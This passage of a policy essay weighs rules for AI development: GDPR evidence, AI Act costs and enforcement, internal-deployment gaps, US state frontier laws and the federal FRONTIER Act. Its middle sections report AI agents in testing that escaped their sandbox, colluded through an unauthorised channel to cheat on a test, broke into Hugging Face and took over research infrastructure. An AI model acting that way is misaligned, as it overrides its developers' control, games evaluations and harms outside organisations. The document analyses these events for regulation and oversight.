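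*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR began. Using a model of how developers decide to launch apps and how consumers choose among them, the paper estimated that the GDPR reduced consumers' long-run benefit from apps by about a third.

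This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the unseen loss from blocked experiments, which is the basis of the innovation objection. Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many launch, some of the missing ones would have become popular. But the link to the GDPR rests heavily on timing, and other changes in the app market could explain part of the fall. The estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of better privacy. The law was working as intended if it removed apps whose business depended on collecting data improperly.

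The third study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), deals with incumbents. It recorded the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

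Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. If three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If their shares change to 59%, 28% and 13%, it rises to about 0.44, an increase of 17%. In the study, Google and Facebook gained the most in relative share. By the end of 2018 the increase had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

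The finding suggests another way regulation could help incumbents, besides fixed costs and regulatory capture. A website that fears being held responsible for how its suppliers handle data may keep the large, familiar suppliers and drop the rest. Exempting small suppliers from a rule would not prevent this, because their customers decide which suppliers to keep.

### Estimates of what the AI Act costs

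The published cost estimates for the AI Act are forecasts from 2021, when the Commission proposed it. The Commission expected an average high-risk system to cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5% to 9% of the system's cost. A business using the system might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

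The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, reached much higher figures. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. A business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

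Mueller had drawn on a cost study that the Centre for European Policy Studies and others prepared for the Commission. Three researchers from the centre, Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), disputed his use of it in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They replied that the costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of AI applications. They also said that the study's estimate of 17% in added costs was a maximum, for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

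Much of the difference for a single company comes from its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it controls its work. The study for the Commission put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance, for a first-year total of up to about €401,400. A maker of medical devices already has such a system and would pay far less to adapt it. A young software firm may have none, and a new one could cost it 4% of a €10 million turnover, while the same amount would be a negligible share of turnover for a €10 billion company.

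Both sides may therefore be right about different companies. The critics' national total looks too high, but their worry about a small firm entering a high-risk field for the first time is reasonable. The act partly addresses this worry by allowing a simplified quality management system, originally only for the very smallest firms and, since the Omnibus, for all small and medium-sized enterprises.

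These figures estimate the cost of regulating uses of AI, even when they are cited against regulating frontier development. They leave out the cost of the duties on models because the 2021 proposal had no separate tier for general-purpose models.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

The GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, from a local clinic to Google. The AI Act's high-risk duties are the part of the Act most like the GDPR, since they too would reach many companies of all sizes. A hospital worried about liability might buy its hiring software from a large supplier even if a start-up's product were better, much as websites kept using Google.

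The results apply much less to the duties above 10^25 FLOP. A company that can pay for a training run of that size can usually afford to test the model. If training cost €100 million and compliance €2 million, compliance would add 2% to the cost. Few small companies compete at this level, so the rule cannot exclude many of them. The main danger to innovation is indirect, because a large developer might keep a model out of Europe and start-ups could not build on it. Representative Lofgren saw the same danger in SB 1047.

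Two features make the act more like the GDPR than its supporters usually suggest. The basic model duties start at far less computation than 10^25 FLOP and cover smaller developers, including some that publish open-weight models. The group above 10^25 FLOP will also grow if the forecasts for 2028 are even roughly right. The privacy studies are good grounds for keeping rules narrow, but they are little evidence against a strict rule that binds about a dozen rich companies, provided that the number stays that low.

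### Objections from European developers

European companies objected to both kinds of duty. In November 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that Europe should regulate AI products rather than the underlying models, and that product makers would then demand safe models from their suppliers. This could work for a hiring tool, whose maker can test it and switch to a different model. It works less well if a model is stolen from its developer or a criminal uses it directly, because no product maker is involved who could demand a safer one.

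In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause both the model duties and the high-risk duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the EU later postponed only the high-risk duties. Mistral signed the code of practice in July 2025 too, which suggests that a leading European start-up found its requirements tolerable, though Mistral may still have wanted the pause.

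Supporters of rules on models answer that such rules help the many European companies that build on models without training any. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise the argument, rules on models concentrate the burden on developers and leave users freer to adopt the technology. For example, the software firm that makes the hiring tool can hardly document the tool's limitations unless the developer of the underlying model discloses the model's limitations.

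Not all small technology companies want weaker enforcement either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents such companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence" (quoted by Tech Policy Press). Virkkunen has argued that competition pushes some companies to release products without enough testing. She told reporters that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

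### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The second set shows that the basic model duties extend well beyond the few developers at the frontier.

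A request for information is an early step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been "very cooperative" until August.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 5 to 15 companies to supervise, that is about two to seven people per company, a far better ratio than New York City could achieve in checking employers. But the unit is small for judging whether frontier models are safe, and the number of covered models is rising. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office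 Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

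Lawyers dispute whether the act applies to such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if the model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The legal analysis that Ansari cites found that the act covers most internal deployment, but this does not settle the dispute, because a company that tests a model is not yet using it in its business. On the Commission's reading, officials could respond once a test had gone wrong, but would have little power over how the developer ran it.

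## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: harm before a model is released

The case for regulating only the use of AI assumes that a model does little harm until somebody uses it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents, and it had not released the main model involved and did not intend to.

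Supporters of development rules had long warned of harm before release, but they usually expected it to come from a stolen or leaked model. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cited the leak of Meta's LLaMA as a precedent. OpenAI's model caused harm before release without having been stolen or leaked.

### What the investigations found

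According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but without any human telling them to, they got out and attacked Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the attack, and announced its role two days later.

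At OpenAI's request, staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate test runs had been using an unauthorised channel to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

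Fortune (2026) reports that the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. This left out most of the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, for example, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant the agents' actions were. The public knows about this mainly from OpenAI's own account.

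The damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But they had gained extensive control of the company's servers and could probably have done much more damage.

Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had also broken out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made only 27 of these incidents public by mid-November. The figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks, so most of the incidents may have been harmless.

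### A breach without a customer

The use rules described earlier would not have applied, because OpenAI's agents were not making decisions about anybody's job or credit, no business had bought the internal model, and Hugging Face was a bystander. A legislature could define "use" broadly enough to include a developer's tests of its own model, but it would then be regulating development.

Rules on use could still affect developers indirectly. Mistral's chief executive, for instance, expected companies that make AI products to demand safe models from their suppliers. A mathematical model published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which one of its creators describes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, gives some reason to doubt that this pressure would be enough. In it, a developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI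 each choose how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either. If the regulator sets a weak minimum for the adapting company alone, the developer may cut its own investment in safety by more than that company adds, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. This result is theoretical and concerns products for sale, so it doesn't show how an actual law would work or how safe internal tests are. It suggests, though, that legislators should not count on customers to make developers careful.

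### What California's company rules required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates AI companies and partly covers their internal use of models. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it did not require OpenAI to report this one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law is mainly about catastrophes, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach was far below both thresholds.

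OpenAI could have filed a report anyway, but the public would have had trouble finding out. CalMatters (2025) explains that the state may not release incident reports in response to records requests and will not publish its first summary of them until 2027.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the omission a mistake. SB 1047 might have done more. If the model had crossed the bill's thresholds, the duties that began before training, such as writing a safety protocol, would have applied to OpenAI. The stricter pre-release duties would not have applied, because they exempted training and evaluation.

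OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants the legislature to strengthen SB 53. Its proposed amendment would make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. OpenAI says it already requires such monitoring for its own most capable models, so the amendment might cost it little while adding to its rivals' expenses. Critics of regulatory capture look for this pattern. The rule could still be good, since the July tests ran without that monitoring.

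### The gap in the law over internal deployment

Six months before the breach, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the treatment of internal deployment in the EU AI Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal.

The federal bill has the plainest gap. It forbids developers to deploy a model without complying, but defines deployment as giving somebody access to the model outside the developer's custody, so a developer that keeps its model to itself cannot violate the ban. The developer would still have to hand over its code, training data and model parameters if officials asked, but they would first have to know that the model existed.

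The California and New York laws require developers to review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Running more than a thousand agents for days might qualify by volume alone. It might not, because OpenAI was testing an experimental model rather than relying on it for its work.

Internal models also change quickly. A developer can retrain one every day and connect it to new tools, and these laws largely let the developer decide when the changes are big enough to require a new assessment. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal risks, but a summary may be out of date when it arrives. In OpenAI's case, unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, so an assessment at the start could have missed it.

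Kwon and Casper's third concern is that regulators have no independent way to learn what internal models exist or what they can do. Internal models don't attract the complaints, outside research and press coverage that released models do. The July attack became public because the victim was another company. In the following week the agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If they had done only that, people outside OpenAI might never have known.

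Rules that closed these gaps might still not have covered the July tests. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, in which a model does useful work for its developer, from the development that comes before it. OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation, the stage at which lawyers also dispute whether the EU AI Act applies. The paper discusses one option that would avoid this difficulty by basing duties on how a system operates, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's tests would have met the second condition, whatever the company called them. But regulators would usually have to rely on the developer to tell them how a system is operating.

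### Hacking law, negligence and California's lawsuit

General law applies whether or not a company has released its model. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an employee had directed the agents to break into Hugging Face, the case would be straightforward. But Fortune reported in July that OpenAI says nobody did so and that the models had no malicious intent. Because prosecutors cannot charge a model, they would probably have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, or knew about it and let it continue.

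Negligence fits the facts better because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Hugging Face could point to the warnings from May onwards and to OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, some in Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face would also have to prove its losses, and American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

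California has a different case. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and it accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on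 the allegations.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It might count differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Those orders could matter far more than the penalties.

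The lawsuit is good evidence for Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology. A state has challenged how a developer tests its models, and it did so without using a rule written for AI. But part of the case relies on what OpenAI had promised the public, and a developer that promised less would be harder to sue for deception.

The suit also shows how hard it can be to investigate an attack afterwards. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that, according to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. If the state's account is right, officials with the power to demand documents still lacked basic information four months after the attack.

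Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission was conducting a wider one into AI developers. In September the state legislators who sponsored the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the agreement as a replacement for legislation.

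### What a licence could have changed

A licence for training, like the one Smith describes, would have covered OpenAI's internal model, whereas a licence required only for release would not have. The authority could have required OpenAI to monitor every test as a condition of the training licence.

Even so, a licence would not have guaranteed a safe test. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment meant to contain the agents. An inspector who saw the same results would probably have approved it.

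Licensing could make such accidents more likely. Like the EU AI Act and SB 1047, it would call for tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI was running such a test when the breach happened. Testing a model without its usual safeguards shows more of what it can do, but also raises the risk of harm. A law that requires more of these tests should therefore also set conditions for containing them.

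Monitoring is the most obvious condition. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A duty to report near misses could also have alerted an outside authority to the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. Officials might not have understood its significance any better than OpenAI's managers did. A legislature could impose both conditions as rules for companies, without requiring a licence.

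### How far liability can replace prevention

Opponents of development rules can accept most of this account and still reject licensing. Careless testing is corporate conduct, and the law can punish it without deciding who may build a model. OpenAI is easy to identify and can pay for the damage, and Hugging Face can sue. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act. It says that after the breach it paused some training, delayed its largest planned run and moved staff to security and safety work, at significant cost.

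OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they do, the owners of computer systems will need better defences, however carefully American developers test. OpenAI's leaders have made a related argument for releasing AI widely and building what they call resilience. They compare this to making cars safer with better roads and seat-belt laws instead of stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California objects in its complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That objection is persuasive for internal tests, because bystanders get little in return for the risk.

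The breach also weakens the objection from liberty, that development rules burden a developer for other people's crimes. The harm came from OpenAI's own test, not from anyone misusing the model, so a rule on testing would have applied to the company responsible.

Pressure after a breach may not prevent another. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. OpenAI had also concluded that the July breach was a failure of security and just as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developer did not intend (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). If so, configuring tests better is only part of the remedy.

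Liability works for harms like those Hugging Face suffered, but much less well for harms too large for a developer to pay for. Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and the developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $50 million, but the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. Spending $20 million on precautions to remove the risk would be well worth it for society, but the threat of a lawsuit would not give the developer enough reason to do it.

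These figures are invented, and the breach does not reveal the real odds of a disaster. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A critic of licensing could reply that even an attack by 700 agents exposed only five datasets, but the damage was small partly because the agents were just trying to cheat on a test.

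## Laws on company conduct, from California's SB 53 to the federal FRONTIER Act

Several legislatures have sought rules that are stronger than lawsuits after the event but milder than licensing. California, New York and Illinois now regulate large developers as organisations. Developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and tell the government when something goes wrong, but they do not need permission to train or release a model. Most of the federal bills of 2026 borrow from these laws, and some would also stop the states from passing more of them.

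### The argument for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for company rules in July 2025. They started from a weakness in SB 1047, its reliance on a compute threshold. Around the time Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and the far smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at both. People disagree about whether o1 would have crossed the bill's threshold, but o1-mini almost certainly would not have.

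A legislature could define training compute more carefully, but a precise definition is hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or a run that fails and has to restart. Developers might also use a covered model to find a way to train models with less compute, and it is unclear whether the next model, trained that way and below the threshold, should be covered. Each question has several defensible answers, so two states with the same threshold could choose different ones, and a model covered in one state could be exempt in the other. Developers could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and officials would have to spend their time checking how much compute each developer had used.

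Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on characteristics of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or computation. By their count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI before it trained o1-mini, however small the training run. It could also address company practices beyond the models themselves, such as how a company protects its secret algorithms or stops an employee from sabotaging its safety systems. The Hugging Face breach supports this part of the argument, because OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and no test of a model would have revealed that organisational fault.

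Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of such a law is to learn about the dangers of frontier AI. Experts disagree about what those dangers will be, when they will arise and how to measure them, and a duty to disclose gives the public better information without settling those disputes first. This partly answers Dickinson's complaint that legislators write guesses about technology into law, since requiring companies to publish a safety plan involves fewer guesses than listing forbidden capabilities. But disclosure alone does not prevent harm, and Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be.

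### Capable companies below the threshold

A rule that covers only companies above a spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The biggest spenders are usually the first to reach a new capability, but better algorithms keep making the same capability cheaper, so most of the developers who followed would soon be below any threshold designed for today's leaders.

A supporter can reply that by then the leading companies would have spent some years testing models with the same capability and reporting what went wrong, so the government would know what to look for. That is an advantage if someone acts on the information, such as by passing a narrow rule for dangerous models of any size. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that rules on companies should be the only ones.

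A threshold based on revenue would also miss a laboratory that raised $2 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing. Its model could be as capable as any on the market, and all its risks would come from internal work, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began. A threshold based on research budgets would cover this laboratory.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom's expert report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires all of these except outside assessment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026.

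The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with a federal draft that copied much of their structure. Each state defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will recognise and respond to catastrophic risks, protect the model's parameters and decide on internal use. The laws differ mainly in the other duties they impose.

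| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
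| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a later violation | $3 million for a later violation |

California and Illinois also require developers to tell employees about their rights and to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This matters most for models that a company uses only internally, because an employee may be the only person able and willing to report that a test has gone wrong.

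These laws only partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan. A company that has never used 10^26 operations in a training run has no duties under them, however much it spends. The laws also require a report on each new release only for frontier models, so a developer could still publish a model like o1-mini without one. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it doesn't extend the laws to capable models trained with less computation.

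The laws also let each company largely set its own standard. California can penalise a developer that breaks the promises in its safety framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. A promise to "test for dangerous capabilities where appropriate" is easy to keep. The best-known incident since SB 53 took effect, the Hugging Face breach, was too small to trigger the law's reporting duty, and the attorney general sued OpenAI under general laws. An auditor like the one Illinois requires could tell the public whether a company follows its framework, but that helps little if the framework is weak.

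### Private overseers in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, separately proposed in 2025 that private organisations should oversee frontier developers. The government would authorise and supervise these organisations. A developer could choose to join one, meet its standards and receive a certificate. In return, the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

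Private overseers could pay specialists more than a government agency can, and they could revise their standards without waiting for legislation. The legal protection would give companies a reason to join, so the state would not have to force them. Li and others had complained that SB 1047 would make developers answer for other people's crimes, and Ball's scheme would remove that fear for developers that accepted supervision.

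Developers might choose the least demanding overseer, which would give overseers that depend on developers' fees a reason to compete by being lenient. This would be a form of regulatory capture without any government official involved. The state could withdraw its authorisation from a careless overseer, but it would need to know enough about AI to recognise one.

Ball's bargain also gives up some of the liability on which opponents of development rules rely. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer many times over, so the public loses little if liability for one is limited. But the victim of a smaller harm, such as a fraud that better safeguards would have stopped, might lose a valuable claim.

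California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would originally have put such a scheme into law. Private bodies designated by the state would have certified developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would also eventually use private overseers, but maintains that compliance with a federal regime should not give a company immunity under other laws. The group's paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the market for independent assurance does not exist yet, so the government should do the checking at first and hand it over only as competent private firms appear. In Virginia, early versions of a bill would have licensed private verifiers, but the law that passed in 2026 only orders a study of the idea.

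Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed out at a December panel that audits need a standard to measure against (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Utah lawmakers are also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Their concern is reasonable, because some employers covered by New York City's hiring law paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it.

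### Preemption without a federal rule

The growth of state AI laws has led technology companies to ask Congress for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Republicans tried twice in 2025 to preempt state laws without replacing them with federal duties for developers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted that summer's budget bill to include a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters cut it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

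In November 2025 President Trump and House Republican leaders turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)). That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order cannot block the states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had still not finished its review of which state laws were onerous, according to National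 Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The administration had more success with direct pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, had proposed a law much like SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold and the heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. In February the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that the bill was "unfixable". It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with almost 70% of the vote.

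### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enacting or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States would keep their general laws and their power over what happens after someone deploys a model. In exchange, the draft would create federal duties modelled on the state frontier laws.

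The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed private auditor every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this might be more lenient than state law, which has no daily cap and could penalize several violations on the same day. For a single breach lasting 30 days, though, the federal maximum would be $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the breach as one violation.

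The draft divided power along the line between development and use, which would have been difficult to apply. The Forum suggests that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that makes a company train or test its chatbot differently might not. Colorado's new act is similarly hard to classify. It regulates decisions about jobs and loans, which is clearly use, but it also makes the developer of a hiring tool document its training data. A company that disliked this requirement could argue in court that the requirement regulates development.

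The draft would have displaced more than the three frontier laws. Trahan's office also named California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of a second California law, which covers watermarks for AI-generated content (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Opposition came from both parties. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also objected to the preemption clause (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter against the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the clause in court to challenge state laws it was not supposed to affect.

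Some people who wanted federal regulation opposed the draft for the same reason. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that the preemption made it harmful on balance. The federal transparency and audit duties and the freeze on state law would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

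### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below. The bill counts a developer's revenue and AI spending together with those of its affiliates, so a developer could not avoid its duties by moving its research into a subsidiary.

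| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model when deploying it; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; report catastrophic risks from internal use |
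| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months | Pay a licensed private organisation to assess its risk management continuously |

These thresholds are much closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would avoid the heavier state duties but fall in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The laboratory in the earlier example, with $2 billion in spending and no sales, would still avoid the safety framework because its revenue is below $50 million. It would have to report serious incidents but would not face audits.

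The bill also keeps the 10^26 threshold. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this figure and the financial ones, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That protects smaller companies as training becomes cheaper, but it does not address dangerous models trained below the threshold.

The bill improves on SB 53's approach to safety frameworks because the under secretary would write minimum requirements, so a company could not satisfy the law with vague promises. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the precautions are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment would be hard, because the verifier might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of thousands of deaths, with no reliable figure for either.

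The FRONTIER Act adopts Ball's idea of licensed private overseers and would require very large developers to hire one. Ball's idea would protect developers from lawsuits in exchange, but the Act's summary mentions no such protection. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the overseers remain independent of the industry.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, and a deliberate breach would be a crime.

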